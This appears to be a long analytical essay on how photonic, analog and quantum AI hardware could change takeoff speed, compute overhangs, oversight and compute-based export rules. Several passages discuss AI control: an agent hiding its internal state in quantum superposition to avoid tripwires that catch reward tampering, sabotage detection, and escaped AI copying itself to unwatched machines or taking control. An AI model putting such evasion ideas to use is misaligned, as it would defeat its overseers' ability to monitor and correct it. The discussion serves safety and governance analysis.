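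Photonics could avoid the energy limit on transistors, because light can pass through a lens or an interferometer without erasing any bits. In 2022, Tianyu Wang and colleagues at Cornell University used an optical neural network to recognize handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy, using less than one photon per multiplication. The light that reached the detector carried about a millionth of the energy an H200 GPU uses per multiplication. But that figure excludes the energy used by the laser, the electronics and the converters. An AI would have to improve those parts before it could benefit from the low energy of the optical step.

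Software improvements need no factory, so the software loop would probably start well before the others. If OpenAI had its automated researcher in March 2028, the system designed a much better photonic processor within six months, and preparing it for volume production took two years, the chip would reach data centers in late 2030. By then AI would have been using GPUs to improve its own software for two and a half years.

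## Would a sudden gain in computing power raise the risk of catastrophe?

The argument that a sudden gain would raise the risk has three premises: AI becomes more capable with more compute, a sudden rise leaves less time for safety work and for governments to adapt, and abundant compute lets developers succeed with brute-force methods that they understand less well. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave much of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) and concluded that faster hardware progress was probably bad for humanity's long-term future. Critics doubt that the gain would be sudden, and its effect depends on how advanced AI is when it happens.

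### Why more compute could mean more danger

People rarely dispute that more compute makes AI more capable, and Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growing compute the key to AI progress. But if each tenfold increase in compute lengthens an AI's time horizon by a roughly constant factor, as Whitfill and colleagues found, a single tenfold increase produces one large improvement and doesn't start a runaway process by itself.

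Losing time does the most harm late in development. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that safety work is worth more when researchers can study powerful models and have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. Governments also need time to respond, which Sandberg (2018) illustrates with nuclear missiles in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the leaders to talk by phone, but only about 5 minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. If AI went from human level to far beyond it within months, governments could carry out existing plans but would struggle to make new ones. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that there will be no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error.

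Bostrom worried about brute force because more hardware means developers need less understanding to build an advanced AI. Sevilla and Moreno raised a similar concern in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, asking whether quantum speedups would let developers find AI designs by raw search instead of working from first principles. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014 because developers already train huge networks whose workings they understand poorly. Another tenfold increase in computing power would mostly extend what they do today.

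### Hardware and the speed of takeoff

Bostrom calls the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a summary by the AI forecaster Katja Grace, gives his model as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the AI smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Plentiful hardware lowers recalcitrance, because a project can make its AI larger or faster, or run more copies of it, just by buying chips. Once AI systems do the AI research, more chips also add optimization power.

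A commenter on the summary objected that if hardware were cheap and useful, developers would have bought it long before their AI reached human level. This is a good objection for ordinary chips, which developers already spend heavily on, but it doesn't apply to a new kind of chip that nobody could have bought earlier.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes a "computing overhang", in which chips keep getting cheaper for years before researchers find the right software for AI. Once they do, they can run copies of the AI on all that hardware, and AIs could soon outnumber people.

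In a talk that Sandberg summarized in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that if hardware limits AI progress, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the limit, there will be plenty of spare hardware when the first human-level AI arrives. They concluded that an early takeoff would probably be gradual and a late one sharp.

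Later models describe the role of hardware in more detail. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's takeoff model and GATE divide research into many tasks. In these models, research effort depends on what share of the tasks AI can do, how much compute runs the AI researchers, and how much runs their experiments. A fast takeoff could happen even without better chips if the software feedback loop that Forethought examines in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is strong enough.

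### How many copies can one budget run?

Today's AI doesn't fit either of Shulman and Sandberg's cases. Developers use all the chips they can get, yet they can still run many copies of a trained network, because training it takes far more computing than running one copy.

The formulas for compute give a rough count. For a model with N weights, training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations and writing one token about 2 × N. Suppose a developer trains a model for T seconds, then uses the same chips to run copies that each write r tokens a second. Then

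copies = (6 × N × D) / (T × 2 × N × r) = 3 × D / (T × r)

The size of a model cancels out when estimating how many copies of it the chips that trained it could run. If training LLaMA-3 70B on its 15 trillion tokens had taken 90 days, the same chips could run about 580,000 copies, each generating 10 tokens a second. The real number would be lower, because the memory wall makes chips less efficient at generating tokens than at training.

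Published estimates are higher, mostly because they cover larger fleets of chips. *Counting AGIs* quotes Davidson's estimates of 3 million parallel copies for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) instead compared the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person gets through while reading, thinking and writing. They estimate 7 million workers in one place and "tens of millions" in another. Both figures apply only to the narrow set of tasks the models could do.

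### The same gain at three different times

If a new chip made all computing ten times cheaper, a developer with the same budget could run ten times as many copies of a given model, but what those copies could do would depend on when the chip arrived.

If the chip arrives before AI can do much AI research, the extra copies of AI systems it can run would mostly serve more customers. The chip would also make training cheaper, bringing advanced AI forward by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 years on recent trends. That would be a real loss of preparation time, but it would come while the systems are still fairly weak. Developers would also put the extra computing power to use well before the dangerous stage, so it wouldn't cause a sudden jump in capability then.

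A gain that arrives while AI is taking over AI research is more worrying. That period may be close. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, thinks that within a year or two an AI could train its own successor from start to finish, at least as a proof of concept with a model behind the frontier. If AI does all the research, a chip that makes both experiments and AI researchers ten times cheaper raises the research input in Whitfill and colleagues' formula tenfold, whatever the value of α, the importance of labor relative to experiments. Progress would speed up less than tenfold, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some experiments take a fixed time. But even doubling the pace would shorten a two-year transition to one year, when safety researchers could make the best use of the time.

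Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AI systems doing research compete with experiments for compute. It argues that a developer should run no copies of these systems if their ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers. That is right if α is close to zero, meaning that ideas are plentiful and experiments are scarce. If α is one half and AI does all the research work, the developer should give half the compute to the copies. The new chip eases the limit on compute in both cases.

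Once AI is superintelligent, the same gain may matter less. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. A tenfold gain would raise that to 10 million copies. But a million such AIs might already be enough if they tried to take control, and if they were safe, adding more would probably do little harm. The main danger from a late gain would be that an escaped AI could run on many more machines, including ones nobody is watching.

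### Would the gain be sudden enough to matter?

Developers already get tenfold gains in computing power without any new kind of computer. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to 1.7 million. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months. A new chip would add to this growth, but it would spread gradually as factories expanded and customers adapted their software. If a tenfold gain took three years to spread, training compute would grow almost 11-fold a year instead of fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, growth would be about 50% faster for three years, which is a serious acceleration but not a sudden jump.

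Cheap computing would also help safety work, because researchers could run more experiments and developers could use more AI monitors to check their AI agents. But if a company gets ten times as many agents along with ten times as many monitors, each agent gets no more checking than before. Sandberg similarly argues that when a process and its controller speed up together, the controller can keep up as before, but when only the process speeds up, the controller may lose track of it. The new chip would speed up automated monitors but not the people who have to respond to their alarms.

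Waiting for advanced AI also carries risks, and some people think Bostrom underestimated them. *Superintelligence 27*, another of Grace's summaries, reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the absence of visible alien civilizations. Something seems to stop life from spreading through space, and it probably isn't AI takeover, because an AI that spread through space would be as visible as its makers would have been. Amodei therefore suggests giving more weight to other dangers, especially those that come before advanced AI. If that is right, delay is more dangerous than Bostrom assumed, but the argument depends on disputed reasoning about what humanity can infer from its own existence.

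### Would a pause create an overhang?

The best-known version of the overhang argument is about pausing AI. If governments stopped large training runs while chips kept improving, developers could make a sudden leap once the pause ended. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists this among the ways a pause could do harm. In its most extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, which would make it ungovernable.

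AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, developers catch up to where they would have been without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate from where they stopped, so there is no leap. The real outcome would probably fall somewhere in between. Catching up fully is hard because developers learn from each large training run how to do the next, and because better AI brings in revenue, investment and research tools that speed up further progress. The overhang also matters only if developers can evade the limit or governments lift it suddenly, because raising the limit slowly would release the extra computing power slowly.

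*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a 2023 essay, argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips, infrastructure and researchers, so developers would have less to catch up with afterwards. A commenter disagreed and estimated the effect of a three-year pause. Better chips would make a training run of the same cost 64 times larger, better algorithms would multiply that by another 64, and higher spending by 8, for a total of about 32,000.

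The figure for chips now looks much too high. At the recent rate of 49% a year, the computing power a dollar buys would grow only 3.3-fold in three years. Algorithms could contribute another factor of 43 in that time if their efficiency kept growing 3.5-fold a year, though a pause that kept researchers from testing ideas at full scale would slow that growth.

But the commenters who expected demand for chips to survive a pause have a good case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that much of the remaining compute goes to smaller language-model companies, openly available models, and AI for images, biology and recommendations. A limit on the largest training runs wouldn't stop those customers from buying chips. A long pause that covered only those runs would therefore probably create a substantial overhang, mostly from better algorithms and unspent money. A short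 pause would not, because training compute grows about 20% in six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's current pretraining delay, so even a full catch-up would be a small jump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, reject the overhang argument as a reason to hurry. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware. Altman's rush to build is a fair reason to doubt how much the argument guided his decisions, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

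One argument against pausing AI development is that a dangerous, sudden jump could follow the pause. The same concern applies to a sudden gain from new hardware, since a developer would experience both in much the same way. By this reasoning, if photonic or analog chips will eventually succeed, it would be safer for them to arrive early and improve steadily than to appear all at once while AI research is being automated.

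### Who gets the hardware first

A chip that every developer can buy speeds them all up but leaves their ranking roughly the same. A developer with exclusive access to a tenfold gain in computing power would move ahead by 0.8 to 1.4 years' worth of progress. It could use that lead to spend longer on safety, but it could also automate research first and pull so far ahead that neither competitors nor its own government could restrain it.

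Exclusive access to non-quantum AI hardware seems fairly unlikely. Startups such as Lumai want many customers, so a developer would have to buy the supplier, reserve its whole output or design the chip itself. Google designed its own chips, the TPUs, and still has close rivals. Quantum computers are more likely to stay with a few owners. Sevilla and Moreno asked whether that could affect the development of advanced AI. Without a quantum algorithm that makes large models cheaper, however, the owners' advantage would be mainly in chemistry and code-breaking.

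Bostrom argues, in Grace's summary, that cheap hardware gives small projects a better chance of building advanced AI, and that those projects are less likely to be careful. So concentrating access to hardware reduces the number of groups that could make a fatal mistake, but increases the danger that one group gains too much power.

Fear of a rival's hardware could be dangerous even if the hardware didn't work. Sandberg cites a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. Competition tends to make the teams neglect safety, especially when they know about one another's progress. False information could have a similar effect. An American developer or official who believed July's headline about Peking University's 100-fold speedup might have cut safety work to keep up with an advance that didn't apply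 to large models.

A sudden gain in computing power could raise the risk of war between nuclear powers. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that if the United States came close to a technology that could neutralize China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to attack first. A hardware breakthrough could create that incentive if Chinese leaders believed it would soon give the United States such a technology, whatever American leaders intended.

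### Putting a number on the risk

Nobody in this debate seems to have estimated how much faster hardware would change the probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's 2026 paper comes closest, but it models when to launch a superintelligence, not the effect of better chips. In its simpler versions, safety work reduces the risk of a catastrophic launch by a constant fraction each year. If that fraction is s and new hardware removes t years of safety work, then

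new risk = old risk / (1 − s)^t

Suppose the risk of catastrophe would have been 20%, and a new chip leaves 1.4 fewer years for safety work. The risk rises to 23% if safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and to 53% if safety work halves it each year. These inputs are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on the yearly effect of safety work, which is very hard to measure.

An estimate of the risk would also need to account for when the hardware arrives. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. A chip that brought that point forward might do little harm if developers still paused to use this period well, but one that arrived during the pause could do much more, particularly if it let a less careful rival launch first. The estimate would therefore need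 to include how quickly the hardware spreads, who gets it, how much it speeds up safety research, and how rivals respond.

Whether a higher risk is worth accepting depends partly on whose lives are counted. Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, who would otherwise have about 40 years left on average. If surviving the launch of a superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 years, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. Anyone who also cares about future generations would demand a far lower risk, because extinction would prevent those people from ever living.

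## Could people still inspect and oversee AI on such hardware?

New hardware could also make AI systems harder to inspect, whenever it arrives. Sevilla and Moreno considered this possibility for quantum computers in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence alignment research*, which they labeled exploratory, and concluded that quantum computing matters little to current alignment research.

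### Why they treat it as a faster black box

They reduce quantum computing to three heuristics:

- Quantum speedup: a quantum computer is at most exponentially faster than an ordinary one, and usually the gain is only quadratic.
- Quantum obfuscation: there is no efficient way to read a quantum computer's state while it is running.
- Quantum isolation: a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without losing at least part of its superposition.

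Sevilla and Moreno treat a quantum computer as a black box that speeds up known calculations. This follows from the speedup heuristic, by which an ordinary computer could do anything a quantum computer does, given exponentially more time. They add that researchers usually state a problem precisely, then solve it in theory, and only later make the solution efficient. Quantum computing had helped with efficiency, but they knew of no case where it had helped anyone state a problem. Since there is no agreed statement of the whole alignment problem, they expected quantum computing to help with alignment only at a late stage.

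They also distinguish two strategies for alignment. Incentive design means building an agent whose goals lead it to behave well, and verifying this in the design. Active oversight means monitoring an agent and stepping in if something looks wrong. They argue that incentive design shouldn't depend on the hardware, just as researchers needn't care whether an agent runs on GPUs. They reviewed three research agendas and found that the work was mostly incentive design.

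A design might be safe on a slow computer but not on a much faster one. One reply is that a design isn't really safe if it relies on the agent never getting exponentially more computing power. That is a sensible standard for an agent's goals but too strict for the controls around it. Developers rely on encryption to protect model weights, for example, and any practical encryption fails against an attacker with exponentially more computing power. Whether such controls would hold against a quantum computer depends on which problems it speeds up.

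### Why nobody can copy a running quantum state

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act on each part of a superposition separately, so a qubit with amplitudes of 0.6 for 0 and 0.8 for 1 would become

0.6 for 00, 0.8 for 11

But two separate copies of that qubit would have the amplitudes

0.36 for 00, 0.48 for 01, 0.48 for 10, 0.64 for 11

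The machine has linked two qubits instead of copying one. Measuring the original doesn't help either, because that destroys the superposition.

An overseer could run the same circuit many times and measure it each time. As with reading out HHL's answer, reconstructing the whole state takes at least about as many runs as there are amplitudes. For 50 qubits, that is about 10¹⁵ runs, or 36,000 years at a millisecond each. An overseer who only needs to check the state against an expected one, and can prepare that expected state, can use a procedure called the swap test to estimate how closely the two match. This takes roughly 10,000 runs for a precision of 0.01, however many qubits there are.

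Overseers can also learn a lot without reading the state. The circuit is a list of operations that an ordinary computer sends to the quantum one, so overseers can record it along with every input and output. Measuring n qubits gives at most n ordinary bits, so a run on 1,400 logical qubits returns no more than 175 bytes. A long circuit may be hard to understand, but so may a long ordinary program, though engineers can pause the ordinary program and look at its memory.

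### The four possible exceptions

Sevilla and Moreno identified four areas of active oversight where quantum computing might matter.

A tripwire that reads an agent's internal state to catch it tampering with its rewards wouldn't work on a quantum computer. An agent could also hide information with ordinary encryption, but that would look suspicious in a system that had no need for it. A superposition would be less suspicious, because a quantum agent might use one simply to calculate faster.

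One proposed solution is a quantum tripwire, an extra qubit that flips if any branch of the superposition meets a forbidden condition. If no branch has flipped the qubit, measuring it doesn't disturb the computation, much as the checks in error correction leave a logical qubit intact. A single measurement would usually miss a branch with a probability of one in a million, but a relative of Grover's algorithm could find it in about a thousand steps. Writing a circuit that recognizes misconduct is harder, and researchers don't know how to recognize it reliably in ordinary AI either.

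In adversarial blinding, the overseer hides from the agent how its reward is produced. An overseer with a quantum computer could base the reward on random patterns that an agent without one can't efficiently calculate. This seems to add little, because long secret random numbers are also unpredictable and need no quantum computer.

Informed oversight is more promising. An overseer with a quantum computer could check some work that would take an ordinary AI exponentially long to check. If an AI proposed a catalyst, for example, the overseer could calculate the energies of the catalyst's electrons. But no known quantum algorithm would help much with detecting sabotage in an AI's code. The scheme also requires keeping the AI away from quantum computers during the check, and Sevilla and Moreno weren't sure this was possible.

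The last area is side effects. Contact with the outside world destroys superposition, but an overseer can't reliably detect such contact by checking whether part of the agent's state has become classical. A qubit can also have a definite value because every branch agrees on it, and the check itself destroys superposition. Isolation doesn't keep an AI contained either, because a program can still send information out if it gives up part of its superposition.

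### Does their premise still hold?

Alignment research is no longer mostly about designing incentives, because developers now train large networks whose goals nobody has written down in a verifiable form. They depend heavily on active oversight, which includes automated monitors that watch AI agents at work, checks of the reasoning that models write out, and interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network. If a large model ran entirely on a quantum computer, researchers would lose most of their ability to look inside it.

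Unless someone finds a quantum algorithm that makes large language models cheaper, an advanced AI would probably be an ordinary network that sends some calculations to a quantum computer. Its weights, internal activity and written reasoning would stay on ordinary chips, where overseers could read them, and only the quantum calculations would be opaque. If running the whole network on a quantum computer became advantageous, that opacity would become a serious problem for alignment.

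### Checking a quantum computer's answers

Overseers would still need to know whether the quantum computer's answers were right. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* describes four ways to check them:

| Method | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Check the answer directly | Multiplying the factors of a number | Few problems have answers that are so easy to check |
| Build a secret into the question | Mahadev's protocol | Relies on cryptography and needs a large quantum computer |
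| Repeat the calculation on another quantum computer | Simulating a material | The answer must be nearly the same each time, and both machines may make the same mistake |
| Simulate the calculation on an ordinary computer | Sampling random circuits | The cost grows exponentially |

Measuring a real sample may be the only way to check a molecule's calculated spectrum. According to the plan, it can also be hard to tell how much a quantum calculation contributed when it is one step in a larger process that includes AI models.

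Building a secret into the question is the most general of these methods. Daniel Gottesman had asked in 2004 whether an ordinary computer could check a quantum one on its own. Earlier solutions gave the checker a small quantum computer, or used two quantum computers that couldn't communicate. Mahadev (2018), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations*, showed that neither is necessary. Her protocol works for any yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer efficiently:

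1. The ordinary computer converts the question into one about physics. If the answer is yes, a certain system has a low-energy state, which the quantum computer can prepare.
2. Checking the energy requires only two kinds of measurement. The standard one shows whether a qubit is 0 or 1, and the Hadamard measurement is sensitive to the signs of the amplitudes. The ordinary computer secretly chooses one for each qubit and sends a matching mathematical function.
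3. The quantum computer applies the functions to its qubits in superposition and sends back the outputs, which tie it to a particular state.
4. The ordinary computer then picks one of two rounds at random. In a test round, the quantum computer must supply inputs that produce the outputs it sent. In a measurement round, it sends measurement results, which the ordinary computer decodes with its secret information.

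For a Hadamard measurement, the function gives the same output for exactly two inputs. A small example is squaring a number and taking the remainder after dividing by 15. Among 1, 2, 4 and 7, the inputs 1 and 4 both give 1, while 2 and 7 both give 4. Anyone who knows the factors of 15 can easily find both inputs. If 15 were replaced by a large enough number, nobody without its factors could do this on an ordinary computer. For a standard measurement, each output comes from only one input, so the ordinary computer can work out the qubit's value from the output. The quantum computer can't determine which kind of function it has received, so it can't tailor false results to the measurement.

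A quantum computer could factor the number in this example, so Mahadev used a different problem, learning with errors. It involves finding a hidden list of numbers from many equations whose answers are all slightly wrong. NIST's main post-quantum standard for key exchange relies on a version of the same problem. An advanced AI that learned to solve this problem quickly could make a false answer pass the check. Claude helped to weaken the signature scheme HAWK, which rests on a different problem but shows that this danger is real. Mantri (2026), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy*, notes that nobody knows whether an ordinary computer can check every efficient quantum calculation without assuming that some problem of this kind is hard to solve.

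In theory, checking a quantum computation now takes far fewer resources. Holler and Natarajan (2026) explain in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation with Quasilinear Resources, from Compiled Nonlocal Games* that the resources needed for Mahadev's protocol grow with the cube of the number of operations, so a calculation 1,000 times longer takes a billion times the resources to check. Their own protocol would need only somewhat more than 1,000 times the resources, although deeper circuits need more rounds of messages. Even the smallest tests of this general kind need at least a million quantum operations, far more than IBM's sampling circuits used.

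These protocols check only that an answer is correct. They can't show why an AI wanted it or what it will do with it.

### Studying a photonic model on a GPU

Some people in AI safety expect a move to photonic hardware to make much of today's interpretability research obsolete. They argue that the first photonic chips might run existing models unchanged, but that developers would then design models around the operations that photonic hardware performs well. Such models might send signals in both directions or encode information in unfamiliar ways.

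Researchers can still inspect current systems. Developers used digital hardware to train all the larger networks that have run on photonic and analog chips, so they still have the exact weights. Researchers can load those weights onto a GPU and study the network. New designs could make some existing methods obsolete, but so would a switch to a very different design on GPUs.

The digital copy isn't a perfect guide, because analog errors can change behavior, as when they made Phi-3-mini less likely to refuse harmful requests. Researchers can add measured errors to the digital copy, but they also need readings from the real chip. Today's analog chips usually provide these, because converters turn each layer's results into digital numbers.

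Engineers have a strong reason to remove those converters. Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, explain that conversion can take more resources than the analog calculation itself, so an ideal chip would digitize only the final output. Overseers could then no longer inspect the layers in between. A developer could avoid this by including converters and switching them on for a sample of runs, because a voltage, unlike a quantum state, survives being read. If reading every layer doubled the energy of a run, doing so for one run in 100 would add only 1% to total energy use.

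A digital copy also tracks an analog machine more closely on some calculations than on others. Ulmann and colleagues report tests of REDAC, a reprogrammable analog computer, against digital calculations of the same equations. For a shock wave in a fluid, the two differed by no more than 0.7% of the jump in velocity. For a vibrating string, they stayed within 6% during the first vibration, but the gap grew over the next 19 vibrations.

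The third test used the Lorenz system, three equations famous for their chaotic behavior. A small difference between two runs grows roughly as

difference at time t = initial difference × e^(0.906 × t)

with t in the system's own units, so a difference of one in a million reaches full size by about t = 15. The analog and digital runs parted after 0.29 seconds. The analog machine still reproduced the growth rate well, at 0.909. For an AI with such dynamics, a digital copy could show how the system tends to behave but not what it did on a particular occasion. Investigators would need records from the machine itself.

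The reply is weakest when a developer trains a model on the analog device, because an exact digital version may never have existed. Ulmann and colleagues describe two such methods, equilibrium propagation and coupled learning. The circuit settles once with its outputs free and once with them pushed slightly towards the right answer. Each weight then changes according to

change in conductance ∝ (free voltage)² − (pushed voltage)²

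where both voltages are those across the device that stores the weight. Training therefore automatically takes the circuit's imperfections into account, and nobody has to measure them.

Researchers could try to read the weights out afterwards. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, warn that attackers can extract stored weights from compromised analog hardware, so overseers could probably extract them too. But the weights alone may not be enough if the network also depends on quirks in the wires and circuits. Researchers could instead train a digital model to imitate the device, but the imitation might reach the same answers in a different way, which is a serious drawback for interpretability.

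### Hinton's mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this kind of computing "mortal". According to CSER's summary of his May 2023 talk, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), a network can use very little power if it learns to exploit the peculiarities of one analog device, but what it has learned is lost when that device fails. Another device can learn to imitate the first one's outputs, but Hinton describes this as "slow and painful". Digital copies of a model, by contrast, can each learn from different data and then average the changes to their weights.

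One GPU can send LLaMA-3 70B's adjustments to another rack in about 1.4 seconds. By comparison, the imitation training that made Phi-3-mini tolerate analog errors took about 230 hours on 96 GPUs, even though Phi-3-mini is a much smaller model and the new version started as a copy of the original.

Ulmann and colleagues apply "mortal computation" more broadly, to any network that has to be tuned to one analog chip. Networks on most of today's analog chips fit this description only to a degree, because developers can train them with generic errors and still have the digital weights.

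Mortal AI would be safer in some ways. A developer couldn't fill a data center with copies of it overnight, which would slow a takeoff. If it escaped human control, it couldn't simply copy itself to other machines, and destroying the device would destroy the model. It would also lack pooled learning, an advantage of digital systems that worried Hinton. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton left Google the same month, partly because he had changed his mind about how humans compare with digital intelligence. In his lecture, he said digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people.

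In other ways it would be more dangerous. Developers can test one copy of a digital model and learn about all of them, but every mortal model is different. If 1% of devices had learned something dangerous, testing 50 at random would miss the problem about 60% of the time, and developers would need to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding it. Analog weights also drift, so a device that passed might need another test after each recalibration. Developers couldn't restore an earlier version or experiment on a spare copy. They might also hesitate to destroy a misbehaving system that they had spent months training and couldn't replace.

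Developers can also tie a model to its chip without making it mortal. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes a chip from the company Taalas that has one model's weights permanently built in. It reports that the chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. Every chip holds the same known weights, so researchers can study the model on a GPU and apply what they learn to all the chips. But if they find a dangerous flaw in the weights, they can correct it only by replacing the chips.

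Truly mortal hardware is unlikely to be used for the largest models, because a developer would have to train every device separately instead of training once and serving millions of users. Hinton thinks digital computers learn better at large scale, since no training method for analog hardware yet scales as well as the standard digital one. Mortal models seem more likely in small devices that must run on very little power, where the benefits and dangers would be smaller.

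## Would limits on computing power still work?

Governments can't easily watch algorithms or researchers, so several of their AI rules apply to computing power instead. The US restricts exports of powerful chips, and the EU and California place extra duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. Both kinds of rule assume chips much like today's. New hardware would weaken the thresholds based on operations more than it would weaken controls on physical equipment.

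### Why regulators use compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four properties that make compute useful for governing AI. Large AI systems are detectable, because they need thousands of specialized chips in data centers that draw a lot of power. Governments can restrict access to chips more easily than to software, because chips are physical objects and anyone can copy software. Compute is also measurable, and a few companies control key steps in making the chips. The paper adds that finding a data center doesn't reveal which AI models it hosts.

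| Property | Photonic processors | Analog in-memory chips | Quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Yes, unless power use falls very far | Yes, unless power use falls very far | Yes, while machines are few and large |
| Possible to withhold | Yes | Yes | Yes, but many customers use them over the internet |
| Measurable | Mostly | Mostly | Not in FLOP |
| Few suppliers | Not for the optical parts | Not for flash memory | Yes, for now |

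Large training runs would still be detectable if chips became moderately more efficient. If new chips used a tenth of the energy per operation, a run that now needs a gigawatt would need 100 megawatts, which is still hard to hide. If they used a thousandth, the figure Naveen Rao of Unconventional AI is aiming for, the run would need one megawatt, about as much as a hospital. The leading developers would probably use the savings to train larger models, so their sites would stay visible. Small sites would be the harder problem, because they could do what only large ones can do today.

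### How the US measures a chip

The main US export rule for AI chips uses a number called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of MACs a second, and the bit length is that of the longer number being multiplied. The rule excludes speed gained by skipping zeros. Without it, Nvidia's H200 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The strictest controls start at 4,800, or at 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area. Lightmatter's photonic processor does 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 1,048, which would fall below both limits even if the rule counted every optical operation.

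It is less clear whether the rule does count photonic processors, though the original version did. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, listed "processing units using photonics or non-linear optics" among the units to count, along with analog multipliers and memristors, a type of analog memory device. An analog signal has no bit length, so the bureau treated every analog operation as 8-bit. That version covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

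That version also counted operations strangely. It counted 2N − 1 operations for a unit that combined N inputs, and it treated each adjustable weight as an input. A photonic unit with 128 inputs and 128 weights would therefore be counted as performing 511 operations per result, while a datasheet would normally give 256. Exporters complained that "operations" had no consistent meaning, and the bureau agreed.

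It introduced TPP a year later, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The new text covers "integrated circuits having one or more digital processing units" and no longer mentions photonics or analog units. Its list of examples still includes in-memory processors and accelerators. A digital in-memory chip is therefore covered if it is fast enough, but there are two ways to read the rule for a chip that multiplies with light or currents:

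- On the narrow reading, only the digital units have to reach the limit, so the analog multiplications don't count.
- On the broad reading, they do count, because TPP adds up all the processing units on the chip and a MAC is a MAC however the chip performs it.

The narrow reading fits the word "digital" better, but the list of examples doesn't seem to be exhaustive, which favors the broad reading. *A Growing Yard*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that the controls catch some ordinary processors (CPUs) that the bureau never listed. But CPUs are digital, so they don't show which reading is right.

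Lumai's machine raises a different problem because the part that multiplies isn't an integrated circuit. Instead, light travels through open space between lenses. The performance density test, which divides TPP by chip area, also works badly for photonics. It counts only the area of logic chips with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. A photonic chip from an older factory would add performance but no area, and for a processor without any advanced logic, the formula would divide by zero.

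Even if the AI chip rule didn't apply to a photonic processor, an exporter might still need a license for the processor or its parts under other entries on the US control list. One entry covers "neural network integrated circuits", a phrase much older than today's AI chips. Another covers some fast modulators, which photonic processors use to encode numbers in light.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also tried an approach that depends less on how a chip calculates. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires a factory or packaging company that exports an advanced logic chip to presume the chip is a controlled data-center chip. A chip counts as advanced if it is made with a process of 16/14 nanometers or below, or has non-planar transistors. The company can overcome the presumption with performance figures from an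 approved designer, or in some cases by showing that the package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion. If an advanced process produced most of them, the presumption would apply despite the optical cores, although the package's low TPP could overcome it.

### What changed in 2026

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened the policy on chip exports to China. The bureau now considers license applications case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including the H200. The exporter must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for chips, ship no more than half as many to China as to US customers, and have an independent US laboratory check the chips'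 performance.

The memory bandwidth limit makes sense for GPUs but not for analog in-memory chips, which compute with their weights where they are stored. IBM's flash chip takes 360 nanoseconds per matrix multiplication at its most efficient setting. At that speed, 18 grids of 512 × 512 4-bit weights would process as much weight data as a GPU reading 6,500 gigabytes a second from memory. But the limit applies to DRAM, and this chip stores its weights in flash, so its measured bandwidth could be zero.

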